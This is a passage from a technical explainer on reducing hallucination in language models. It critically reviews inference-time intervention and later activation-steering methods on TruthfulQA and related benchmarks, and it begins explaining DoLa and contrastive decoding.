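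The equation also shows that ITI applies the same shift whether the model was about to repeat a myth or answer correctly. This is a limitation, because the method has no step that detects and corrects errors. The effect on the output still depends on the question, because later layers process the altered residual stream differently in each case.

### Results on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues tested ITI mainly on TruthfulQA, which also supplied the training data. For the main results, they split the questions in half, used one half to choose the heads and compute the directions, tested on the other half, and then swapped the two. Because both halves were written by the same people and contain the same sorts of misconception, the results only measure how well ITI works on new questions of a familiar type.

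The table gives their results before and after ITI. Cross-entropy and KL divergence, explained below, measure how far ITI disturbs the model's ordinary predictions.

| Model | True\*informative (%) | True (%) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 2.16 → 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 2.56 → 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 2.63 → 3.36 | 1.41 |

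Alpaca's combined score doubled and stayed close to its share of true answers, so refusals cannot explain much of the gain. Vicuna's share of true answers rose by 33 points but its combined score rose by only 22.5, which means many of the additional true answers were uninformative.

The multiple-choice scores changed much less. Alpaca's MC1 rose only from 27.8% to 31.9%. ITI evidently changed what Alpaca wrote far more than how it ranked the reference answers, so the two tracks give very different impressions of the method.

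The choice of direction strongly affected the results. On LLaMA-7B, with the strength tuned separately for each direction, random directions gave a true\*informative score of 31.2%, barely above the unsteered model's 30.5%. Contrast-consistent search gave 33.4%, the probe's own weights 34.8%, and the difference between the means 42.3%. The random directions serve as a control, showing that disturbing the chosen heads does not by itself make answers more truthful. The probe weights' low score fits the previous section's geometric argument that the best direction for separating two classes need not be the best one to steer along.

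Small differences in these scores mean little. When Li and colleagues repeated their experiments with different random seeds, ITI's results varied by about five points, more than the gap between the scores for random directions and probe weights. An appendix also reports that 54.5% of the steered LLaMA-7B's answers were true, compared with 45.1% in the main comparison, so the size of the gain probably depends on the settings of the run. These variations are too small to explain the advantage of the difference in means.

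ITI needs few labelled questions. In a separate test, Li and colleagues took their training data from only 5% of TruthfulQA, about 40 questions, and LLaMA-7B with ITI still scored 43.5%.

### How much the choice of heads matters

Li and colleagues found that steering only the selected heads worked better than steering every head. The usual explanation, given by IBM, is that the direction computed for a head with no information about truth is mostly noise, and adding noise to hundreds of heads damages the output.

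A stricter test is whether the *most accurate* heads work better than any other small set. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) provides evidence from a related method, which also adds a constant vector to a few heads but finds the vector by training it on pairs of true and false answers. With vectors trained on the heads that ITI's ranking selects, Llama 2-7B reached an MC1 of 57.1%, against 46.6% with randomly chosen heads. Random heads did nearly as well as ITI's selection on Llama 2-13B (54.3% against 56.5%) and Google's Gemma-7B (55.2% against 56.7%), at least once training had fitted the vectors to them.

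The vector seems to be a bigger weakness. ITI gave Llama 2-7B an MC1 of 33.4%, while trained vectors on heads chosen in the same way gave 57.1%. Constant shifts can therefore change how the model ranks answers far more than ITI's shifts do. Some of the difference may arise because training on TruthfulQA pairs can also teach a model what the benchmark's true answers tend to look like.

Yin and colleagues also used ITI on MQuAKE, a test of reasoning from altered facts. The model must imagine that some fact is different and answer a question that depends on the change, so the correct answers are generally false in the real world. With directions computed from examples of this task, ITI raised accuracy from 18.9% to 34.5% on Llama 2-7B and from 23.3% to 49.5% on Gemma-7B. ITI uses whatever separates answers labelled right from answers labelled wrong, and whether that has anything to do with truth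 depends on the labels.

### Independent runs

IBM's version on LLaMA-7B follows the published method, with 48 heads and a strength of 15. Its ten most accurate heads are all in layers 11 to 18, which agrees with the original finding that the useful heads are in the early to middle layers. The best head classified 79.7% of answers correctly, compared with the 83.3% that Li and colleagues reported.

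In IBM's tests, steering raised MC1 from 27.5% to 34.0% and MC2 from 41.7% to 44.7%. These gains are inflated, because IBM computed the directions from 797 of the 817 questions and then tested on all 817. It also averaged log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer instead of summing them, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of other papers.

The breakdown by category is more informative than the averages, since it shows that ITI did harm even on questions it had trained on:

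| Category | MC1 without ITI | MC1 with ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 7.7% | 61.5% |
| Superstitions | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Misconceptions | 24.0% | 41.0% |
| Health | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| Law | 29.7% | 26.6% |
| Sociology | 30.9% | 16.4% |
| Conspiracies | 60.0% | 44.0% |
| Confusion of places | 46.7% | 6.7% |

Some categories have few questions, so the individual percentages are rough. Still, the pattern makes it hard to believe that a single direction represents truth. The same shift that steers the model away from superstitions steers it towards the wrong answer when two places are easy to confuse. ITI made almost no difference in health and law, where a false answer could do real damage.

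Yin and colleagues found modest gains on later models. ITI raised MC1 from 28.4% to 33.4% on Llama 2-7B and from 29.1% to 32.7% on Llama 2-13B, but lowered it from 31.5% to 29.7% on Gemma-7B. They also had GPT-4 grade written answers:

| Model | True (%) | Informative (%) | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 35.7 | 92.7 | 33.1 |
| Llama 2-7B with ITI | 52.3 | 81.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 2-13B | 38.6 | 93.9 | 36.3 |
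| Llama 2-13B with ITI | 46.9 | 78.5 | 36.8 |

The improvement on the 7B model is close to what Li and colleagues reported for LLaMA-7B. The 13B model barely improves, because the loss of informativeness cancels most of the gain in truthfulness.

Even these figures may overstate the benefit of ITI. The last column matches the product of the two averages, which can be higher than the share of answers that are both true and informative. Refusals count as true, so in the worst case every uninformative answer was true, and the share that was both would be the first column minus the share of uninformative answers. That share would rise from 28.4% to 33.7% for the 7B model, about half the apparent gain, and fall from 32.5% to 25.4% for the 13B model. The real figures lie somewhere between this worst case and the table, so the 13B result gives no good evidence that ITI helped.

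### Transfer to other question sets

Li and colleagues tested whether directions learned from TruthfulQA also help on ordinary factual questions, as they should if ITI had found a general direction for truth. They used Natural Questions (real search queries), TriviaQA (quiz questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects). Natural Questions and TriviaQA don't include false answers, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write a plausible one for each question and checked whether the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one.

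Yin and colleagues later used the same versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA to test ITI on Llama 2-7B-Chat. The table shows each model's accuracy before and after ITI, which used directions from TruthfulQA for both models.

| Test | LLaMA-7B (Li and colleagues) | Llama 2-7B-Chat (Yin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% → 51.3% | 62.9% → 60.6% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% → 91.1% | 76.5% → 72.7% |
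| MMLU | 35.7% → 40.1% | 40.3% → 37.3% |

The original gains are between 1.5 and 4.7 points. The largest is the least impressive, because it only took LLaMA-7B from slightly below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers, to slightly above it. On the chat model, ITI lowered all three scores by 2 to 4 points, although it raised MC1 on TruthfulQA from 33.7% to 40.0%. The two experiments differ in model and prompting, so the second does not refute the first, but together they give little reason to expect an intervention learned from TruthfulQA to reduce hallucination elsewhere.

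Poor transfer is unsurprising because probes trained on TruthfulQA did badly on other datasets. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that different tasks have different truthfulness directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) adds that the directions fail to generalize to harder tasks and change with the instructions in the prompt.

ITI's poor transfer may be due more to the training questions than to the method. *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* (2024) tested a variant of ITI with adjustable strength on five models. The variant transferred poorly when trained on TruthfulQA, but when trained on TriviaQA it did nearly as well on other question sets as when trained on those sets directly. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, which is closer to the content of most factual questions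 than TruthfulQA's misconceptions are.

### Truth against informativeness

As $\alpha$ increases, ITI's true\*informative score rises and then falls. Li and colleagues found that under strong steering, the model increasingly answers "I have no comment." Tuning $\alpha$ therefore involves a tradeoff between truth and informativeness.

Both the prompt and the training data encourage the model to reply "I have no comment". The prompt tells it to give this reply unless it is completely certain of the answer. The training data comes from TruthfulQA, which lists the same reply among the true answers to some questions, including "What's a fact that all truthers know?". The average activation on true answers therefore includes some refusals, so the difference between the means for true and false answers points partly towards refusing.

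An invented example shows how a steady push can produce the curve. Suppose that a model is choosing between a myth, the correct answer and a refusal, and that each unit of steering adds 0 to the logit of the myth, 1 to that of the correct answer and 2 to that of the refusal. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Steering | Myth | Correct answer | Refusal | True in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
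| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 97.5% |

As the shift gets stronger, the share of true answers, counting refusals as true, keeps rising. Probability first moves from the myth to the correct answer, then from the correct answer to the refusal, which the shift boosts more.

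Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this behaviour is typical of steering along a difference in means. In a simplified model of next-token prediction, almost every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls as $\alpha$ increases. The exceptions are the tokens that steering favours most, whose probabilities keep rising, and those it favours least, whose probabilities keep falling. Tokens related to the target concept peak later than the others, so there is a range of strengths at which steering has its intended effect without a few tokens dominating.

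Strong steering also has a general cost, which Li and colleagues measured on ordinary web text. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so a higher value means worse predictions. KL divergence compares the next-token distributions with and without steering,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

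and is zero only if they are identical. For LLaMA-7B, the rise in cross-entropy from 2.16 to 2.41 means that the typical probability of the correct next token (its geometric mean) fell by about 22%. For Vicuna, which reached the highest share of true answers, it fell by about half. Some of this cost is unavoidable, since a model trained to predict web text will usually predict it less well after any change. But halving the probability of the right token is a substantial disturbance for a method whose appeal is that it changes so little.

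Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive the shape of this cost. For small $\alpha$, cross-entropy increases by approximately

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{Var}_j\big(M(Z)\big).$$

Here $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs, and $M(z)$ measures how much more likely token $z$ is in examples that express the target concept than in those that do not. The variance is taken over tokens $Z$ drawn from the model's own predictions in that context. The formula has no linear term in $\alpha$ because a fully trained model is at the minimum of its loss, where a small step in any direction barely changes the loss. The increase in loss then grows with the square of the step. At very large $\alpha$ it levels off, because the steering vector outweighs the prompt and the model makes the same predictions whatever the user wrote. Experiments on eleven language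 models showed both the initial quadratic growth and the plateau.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They derive bounds under which the desired behaviour improves linearly with the size $\alpha$ of the steering vector, while the probability of answering unrelated questions correctly declines quadratically. If the benefit is $a\alpha$ and the loss is $b\alpha^2$, the net gain is greatest at $\alpha = a/(2b)$, falls to zero at $\alpha = a/b$ and is negative beyond that, so steering can be worthwhile if it is kept moderate.

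Neither analysis covers ITI itself. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer the residual stream rather than single heads, and most of their target concepts are moods, traits and topics such as joy, evil and mathematics. Wolf and colleagues tested harmlessness and racism. The general shape should carry over to ITI, but the best strength has to be found by experiment. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also report that the peak moves from one prompt to the next, so using a single $\alpha$ for every question, as ITI does, will be too weak for some and too strong for others.

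## Later steering methods that adapt the direction, the strength or the layer

ITI uses the same vectors for every question and the same strength for every token, and it doesn't adjust for how later layers will transform the shift. Researchers have since tried to fix each of these weaknesses, and some report much larger gains on TruthfulQA. To judge those gains, readers need to know whether the steering directions came from TruthfulQA, how many questions the test used, and how steering affected the model's other abilities.

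### Fitting the shift to the question

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-CAS*, replaced the fixed vector with an *agent*, a small network that picks a different change for each question. The agent learns by reinforcement: it tries changes and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Each attempt has four steps:

1. The agent receives a numerical summary of the question, scores for the model's ordinary answer and for the best answer so far, and the number of attempts already made.
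2. It chooses a group of neurons (single numbers in the activations), a type of change, such as adding noise, scaling or setting to zero, and the size of the change.
3. The model answers again with those neurons altered.
4. For free-form answers, a Llama-2 model acts as judge and scores the new answer for hallucination, relevance and fluency. The reward is a weighted sum of the improvements, with a bonus for exploration.

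Within the chosen group, a mask decides how strongly to alter neuron $i$ on question $x$:

$$m_i(x) = M_i \, a_i(x).$$

$M_i$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 that stays the same for all questions. $a_i(x)$, also between 0 and 1, estimates how much the neuron contributed to the output on the current question. A neuron changes a lot only if both numbers are high. This flexibility adds work, because the agent can't choose anything until it has an ordinary answer and a grade for it.

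On Llama-2-7B-chat, the share of true answers to TruthfulQA rose from 66.8% to 75.1%, while the share of informative answers fell from 99.5% to 94.2%. The combined score, again the product of these two shares, rose from 66.5% to 70.8%. Given these shares, the percentage of answers that were both true and informative must have risen by at least 2.5 points.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, raised the share of true answers to 71.6% but cut informativeness to 83.8%, so its combined score fell to 60.0%. SADI is simpler than the learned agent but also adapts its vector to the input, and its combined score was 69.7%, one point below the agent's. Adapting the vector seems to have preserved informativeness, but reinforcement learning added little.

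Zhang and colleagues also measured other abilities. The agent raised exact matches on TriviaQA from 41.6% to 44.3%, compared with 43.2% for CAA. On four multiple-choice tasks, CAA's fixed vector did almost as well as the agent, averaging 73.4% against 73.7%. The largest gains came on StoryCloze, where the model chooses between two endings to a story. Mistral-7B rose from 21.5% to 34.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. A model so far below chance is probably mishandling the answer format, and the intervention may have partly corrected that.

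Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, make the shift depend on the activation without training anything. Their method, HiDRA, multiplies an activation $x$ by a random matrix $A$ to get a much longer vector, with 8,192 or 16,384 numbers. It then applies a function $\sigma$ that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a slope such as 0.7. In this larger space it adds the difference $d$ between the two class averages, and then it reverses both operations:

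$$x \leftarrow A^{\dagger}\,\sigma^{-1}\big(\sigma(Ax) + \alpha d\big).$$

$A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which maps the long vector back to the original space. Without $\sigma$, the two projections would cancel and leave ordinary steering along the difference in means. Reversing $\sigma$ enlarges the change wherever $Ax$ is negative, so different activations receive different shifts.

The motivation is that two classes can have the same average but different spreads. For example, if true statements lie at 2 or −2 along one coordinate and false ones at 1 or −1, both classes average 0 and the difference in means is zero. With two projections, $x$ and $-x$, and a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs, the true statements average (0.5, 0.5) after $\sigma$ and the false ones average (0.25, 0.25). Pham and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the larger space can separate classes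 better in this way.

As with probes, better separation doesn't guarantee better steering. In the same example, a false statement at 1 becomes (1, −0.5) in the larger space. Adding the difference (0.25, 0.25) gives (1.25, −0.25), undoing the slope gives (1.25, −0.5), and mapping back gives 0.875, which is farther from the target of 2 than where the statement started. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and usually differ in their averages too, so HiDRA may still work in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that it will.

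The TruthfulQA test is too small to be conclusive. Pham and colleagues split 81 questions between computing the direction and evaluating it. The reported shares of true answers differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 test questions. At the best of eleven strengths, the product of truth and informativeness rose from 38.5% to 42.7% on Gemma-2-2B and from 34.9% to 39.1% on Llama-3-8B. On Gemma the share of true answers fell from 70% to 67.5%, so the whole gain came from informativeness. With 40 questions, the sampling error on a share of 70% is about 7 points, which is larger than either gain.

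Stronger evidence for HiDRA comes from a multiple-choice test of 50 held-out questions about hallucination. HiDRA lowered the average probability that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B assigned to the hallucinated option from 0.29 to 0.08, while CAA lowered it to 0.24. Scores on shortened versions of common benchmarks mostly changed by no more than a few points.

### Adjusting the strength by feedback

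*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) treats steering as a control problem. Its method, A-LQR, measures how far each activation is from a target and shifts it in proportion to that distance.

At each layer $l$ they compute the difference in means $d_l$ between true and false answers, and scale it to a direction $v_l$ of length 1. The product $v_l^\top x_l$ then measures how far the residual stream $x_l$ at the last token extends in the truthful direction. The target is $\lambda \lVert d_l \rVert$, a chosen multiple of the distance between the two averages. The layer receives the shift

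$$u_l = \big(\lambda \lVert d_l \rVert - v_l^\top x_l\big)\, G_l v_l,$$

where the matrix $G_l$, called the *gain*, determines how to respond to the gap. Suppose that the target is 3 and the gain simply halves its input. An activation at 1 gets a push of 1, one at 2.8 gets a push of only 0.1, and one at 4 gets pulled back by 0.5. ITI would push all three equally.

The gain also takes later layers into account. A small change $\delta_l$ to the stream before a layer comes out as roughly $J_l \delta_l$, where the matrix $J_l$ (the Jacobian) records how each output number responds to each input number. With steering, the deviation from the target therefore evolves as

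$$\delta_{l+1} \approx J_l \delta_l + u_l.$$

The linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control theory since 1960, finds the pushes that minimize

$$\sum_l \big(\delta_l^\top Q\, \delta_l + u_l^\top R\, u_l\big).$$

$Q$ sets the penalty for missing the target and $R$ the penalty for large pushes. The solution works backwards from the last layer:

$$G_l = (S_{l+1} + R)^{-1} S_{l+1} J_l.$$

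Here $S_{l+1}$ measures the total penalty that an error at the next layer would incur from there to the end of the network. If later layers would amplify the error, $S_{l+1}$ is large and the controller corrects the error early. If the error would matter little, the controller corrects it very little, which avoids disturbing the model unnecessarily.

Skifstad and colleagues compute the gains once, around the average activations for true answers, and reuse them for every prompt. The vector $G_l v_l$ is therefore the same for all questions, and only the size and sign of the push adapt. Reusing the gains makes sense only if the Jacobians are similar from prompt to prompt. On Gemma-2-2B, a similarity score reached about 0.8 out of 1 in early and late layers but only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts about the same concept, so the approximation is weakest there.

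The method is slower and uses more memory than ITI's stored bias. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced speed from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and the gain matrices took up 2 GB of memory in addition to the model's 9.6 GB.

### Truthfulness gained and general ability lost

Skifstad and colleagues tested A-LQR on TruthfulQA and, to check general ability, on MMLU's exam questions. The table gives the true\*informative score followed by the MMLU score, both in percent, for four of their seven models. ActAdd adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. ODESteer, another method from 2026, uses differential equations to derive its shifts from the current activation, but doesn't account for later layers. S-PID is a simpler feedback controller with the same target as A-LQR but no model of the layers.

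| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.6 / 51.9 | 46.2 / 64.7 | 53.2 / 78.8 | 55.3 / 82.8 |
| ITI | 47.5 / 54.0 | 53.2 / 67.2 | 57.0 / 79.0 | 53.2 / 83.0 |
| ActAdd | 59.0 / 35.3 | 59.1 / 46.6 | 55.9 / 61.0 | not tested |
| ODESteer | 63.5 / 52.9 | 62.4 / 59.6 | 71.6 / 78.1 | not tested |
| S-PID | 58.3 / 50.8 | 63.0 / 64.4 | 61.5 / 75.9 | 78.5 / 79.2 |
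| A-LQR | 67.8 / 48.8 | 63.6 / 65.0 | 76.3 / 71.7 | 84.7 / 75.4 |

ITI does poorly on these newer models. Its true\*informative score rose on four of the seven and fell on the other three, and its best gain was 7 points. A-LQR gained between 17 and 29 points on every model.

A truthfulness score alone can be misleading. ActAdd scores clearly higher than ITI on TruthfulQA, but it also lowers accuracy on MMLU. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised the share of true answers from 50.6% to 67.9%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 51.9% to 35.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU accuracy also fell by 15 to 19 points on four other models. On the sixth model, which has one billion parameters, it fell from near chance to chance.

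A-LQR does less damage, but it still lowers MMLU scores by more than 7 points on each of the two largest Qwen models, which also show the largest gains in truthfulness. On the 32B model, the share of wrong MMLU answers rose from 17% to 25%. Small changes in MMLU mean little, since the unsteered Gemma-2-2B scored 51.9% in this experiment and 54.5% in another by the same group. ODESteer arguably had the better trade-off on the 14B model, where it gained 18 points on TruthfulQA and lost less than one on MMLU.

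S-PID has the same target as A-LQR, so comparing them indicates how much modeling the later layers helps. A-LQR was ahead by 15 points on Qwen-2.5-14B and by about 10 on Gemma-2-2B, but the two were nearly equal on both Llama models. Feedback alone accounts for much of the improvement.

The absolute scores deserve caution. Skifstad and colleagues computed the directions from the true and false answers in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice track and tested on its generation track. Both tracks use the same questions, and the paper describes no held-out set, so the vectors may encode the reference answers to the test questions, or at least the benchmark's style of true answer. The other steering methods had the same advantage, which makes the comparison between methods fairer than the comparison with the unsteered model. Two other baselines, omitted above, have identical truthfulness scores and error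 margins on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which looks like a copying error.

The MMLU results are less affected by this problem, because Skifstad and colleagues did not tune the methods to MMLU. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so it doesn't measure whether a steered model writes more accurate biographies or answers ordinary questions better. None of the large gains in the table come from a test of either ability.

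### Spreading the shift over the layers

Most steering methods either alter one layer or treat many layers alike. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, instead let the strength rise and fall smoothly with depth. At layer $l$ they add a direction with strength

$$\alpha_l = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(l-c)^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

a bell curve (Gaussian) with centre $c$ and width $w$. In a 32-layer model with $c = 16$ and $w = 4$, layer 16 gets the full strength of 1, layers 12 and 20 get 0.61, layers 8 and 24 get 0.14, and the outermost layers get almost nothing. To find the direction for each layer, the researchers ran pairs of prompts designed to elicit honest and dishonest behaviour, subtracted the activations, and took the main axis of the differences.

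Their test was MASK, a 2025 benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. The evaluator asks the model about a proposition in neutral terms, treats the answer as the model's belief, and then pressures the model to say something false. The model counts as honest if its statement under pressure matches that belief. A model that repeats a myth in both answers therefore counts as honest, so a better MASK score need not mean fewer hallucinations. The benchmark is still useful here because, in each failure, the model outputs a different answer under pressure from the one it can give when asked neutrally.

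The bell curve improved honesty over the unsteered model and over steering a single layer in six of seven models, according to the paper's abstract. Its conclusion counts only five wins over a single layer. Four of the results were as follows:

| Model | Unsteered | Single layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |
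| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | not stated | 38.0% |

Single-layer steering made both Qwen models less honest but worked best on Mistral, so the better method depends on the model. Góral and colleagues tested whether the shape of the curve mattered and not just the total amount of steering. On two models, the bell curve beat the same total spread at random, evenly over all layers, or evenly over a band around the best single layer.

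They tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK but reported scores on the whole benchmark. This should inflate the results somewhat, though the single-layer baseline had the same benefit. They did not test other abilities, so the gains in honesty could have come with losses like those of ActAdd.

### Predicting where steering will work

Choosing a layer usually means trying many. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a cheaper guide based on early exit. For a set of prompts with known one-word answers, one counts how often the early-exit prediction at each layer is correct. The resulting accuracy needs no training. Billa also trains a small nonlinear network to recover the answer from the same layer, and distinguishes three situations:

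- If the small network fails, the layer does not yet represent the answer, and no steering method should work there.
- If the network succeeds but early exit fails, the information is present in a form that the output head cannot read. Steering along a difference in means then has little effect, although a nonlinear method might succeed.
- If early exit succeeds, steering along a difference in means should work.

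The reasoning is that adding a vector $d$ to the residual stream changes the logits by roughly the output head applied to $d$. Steering makes the target word more likely when this change raises its logit relative to those of other words. If the change raises the logits of unrelated words instead, the vector cannot help, however well it separates the classes.

Billa tested this on 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models. The best early-exit accuracy at any layer predicted the greatest effect of steering, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. Questions about continents had high early-exit accuracy and responded strongly to steering, while most questions about odd and even numbers did neither. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 22 of 26 changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer, a common default,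 had no effect.

A trained linear probe classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering at the early layers achieved nothing. ITI ranks heads by the accuracy of their probes, so this result suggests that it may select heads that carry information about truth but have little influence on the output.

The prediction is less reliable than the correlations suggest. Part of the pattern comes from concepts that early exit can't decode at all and that steering can't affect. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.5 on two smaller models, though it stays above 0.8 on three others. The correlation also depends on comparing similar tasks. Across five more varied ones, including arithmetic, geography and analogies, Billa found a correlation of only 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

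Broad behaviours may also follow different rules from single words. Billa found that a direction for refusing requests separated the classes well at the middle layer of a small Llama model, and steering there worked. Góral and colleagues found that the best single layer for honesty in Llama-3.1-8B was layer 10 of 32. Truthfulness is closer to these behaviours than to single words, since a true answer has no characteristic next word. Billa's single-word vectors push towards a word the researcher chose in advance, such as "Paris", whereas a method against hallucination has to work without being given the answer.

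## DoLa: choosing tokens by contrasting late and early layers

DoLa rescores the candidates for the next token, favouring those whose probability grows by the largest factor between an earlier layer and the last. Unlike steering, it doesn't change the activations. It needs no training or labelled directions, but it does need some test examples to choose which layers to compare. It adapts contrastive decoding, which compares the predictions of two separate models, to compare layers within one model.

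### Contrasting a large model with a small one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to improve the quality of long generated texts rather than their accuracy. Always choosing the most probable text leads to repetition, while random sampling leads to text that drifts off topic. Small models have such faults more severely than large ones, so a comparison of the two can reveal which tokens to avoid. The researchers call the large model the *expert* and the small one the *amateur*, and score each candidate token $x$ by

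$$\log p_{\mathrm{exp}}(x) - \log p_{\mathrm{ama}}(x).$$

In one example, the expert assigns much of its probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text already contains, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The amateur also assigns "Honolulu" a high probability, so the subtraction moves "1961" to the top.

Subtraction alone can also give nonsense tokens high scores. In the same example, the expert gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion, but the amateur's probability is nearly 40,000 times lower, so "NetMessage" gets the highest score. Sensible tokens can also score too low when the choice is easy. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the only sensible token has a score close to zero.

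To prevent both errors, Li, Holtzman and colleagues restrict the choice to tokens that the expert finds plausible:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{head}} = \{x : p_{\mathrm{exp}}(x) \ge \alpha \max_w p_{\mathrm{exp}}(w)\}.$$

With DoLa's setting of $\alpha = 0.1$, a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to pass the cut-off. "NetMessage" fails, and after "unic" only "orn" passes, so the contrast has no effect there. Without the cut-off, MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text that runs from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.92 to 0.01.

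O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the weighted form of contrastive decoding given earlier, with $\beta$ for the strength of the contrast. Written in probabilities and restricted to the plausible tokens, it is

$$p(x) \propto p_{\mathrm{exp}}(x) \left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{exp}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ama}}(x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. As $\beta$ grows, the expert's probability matters less, until the choice depends only on the ratio, as in the original method. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, LLaMA-65B's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at $\beta = 0.25$ but fell to 44.6% at $\beta = 1$. An amateur model with 1.5 billion parameters improved results, while one with 7 billion worsened them.

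These gains came on problems where the model wrote out its reasoning. On two tests of factual recall, the same contrast between a strong and a weak model lowered accuracy slightly, from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA.

### Taking the weaker predictor from inside the model

A second model takes up memory, and a suitable one may not exist. In *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023) replaced the second model with a middle layer of the expert itself. They attached new output heads to the layers of two small models, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-Neo-125M, and trained only those heads. In GPT-2 Medium, they contrasted the last layer, layer 24, with layer 12. They again aimed to improve the prose. With greedy decoding on Wikipedia passages, a diversity score that penalizes repeated phrases rose from 0.21 to 0.75. According to Chuang and colleagues,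 Gera's group also found that the method increased hallucination.

DoLa, which appeared a few months later, differs in two ways. It uses the model's existing output head to get the early layer's prediction, so it needs no training. It also chooses the early layer separately for each token, on the reasoning that predictions of names and of words like "the" form at different layers.

### One decoding step

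Let $h_j$ be the residual stream at the last token after layer $j$, and let $\phi$ be the output head. The model has $N$ layers, and layer 0 is the word embedding. DoLa first computes an early-exit distribution for each candidate layer:

$$q_j(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\phi(h_j)\big)_x.$$

The same formula at layer $N$ gives the model's ordinary prediction, $q_N$.

Next, DoLa picks the candidate whose prediction differs most from the final one. Chuang and colleagues call this the *premature layer*, $M$, and the last layer the *mature* one. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two:

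$$M = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \mathrm{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, A) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, A), \quad A = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the set of candidate layers. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for distributions with no overlap. DoLa takes the maximum because a large divergence means the model's prediction changed a lot after that layer, perhaps when later layers added a fact.

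We can return to "The capital of Washington State is" with invented probabilities. The last layer gives Seattle 0.40, Olympia 0.35 and everything else 0.25. In the same order, layer 16 gives 0.38, 0.05 and 0.57, and layer 28 gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If we treat "everything else" as a single outcome, the divergence from the last layer is 0.095 for layer 16 and 0.002 for layer 28, so DoLa picks layer 16.

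It then scores the tokens by the log ratio of late to early probability, with the same cut-off as before:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge 0.1 \max_w q_N(w), \\[2mm] -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A softmax over these scores gives the new distribution, $\hat p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathcal{F})_x$. Softmax undoes the logarithm, so each surviving token's new probability is its ratio divided by the sum of the surviving tokens' ratios. The table adds a junk token to the example to show what the cut-off does. The probabilities in the last two columns are normalized over these three tokens only.

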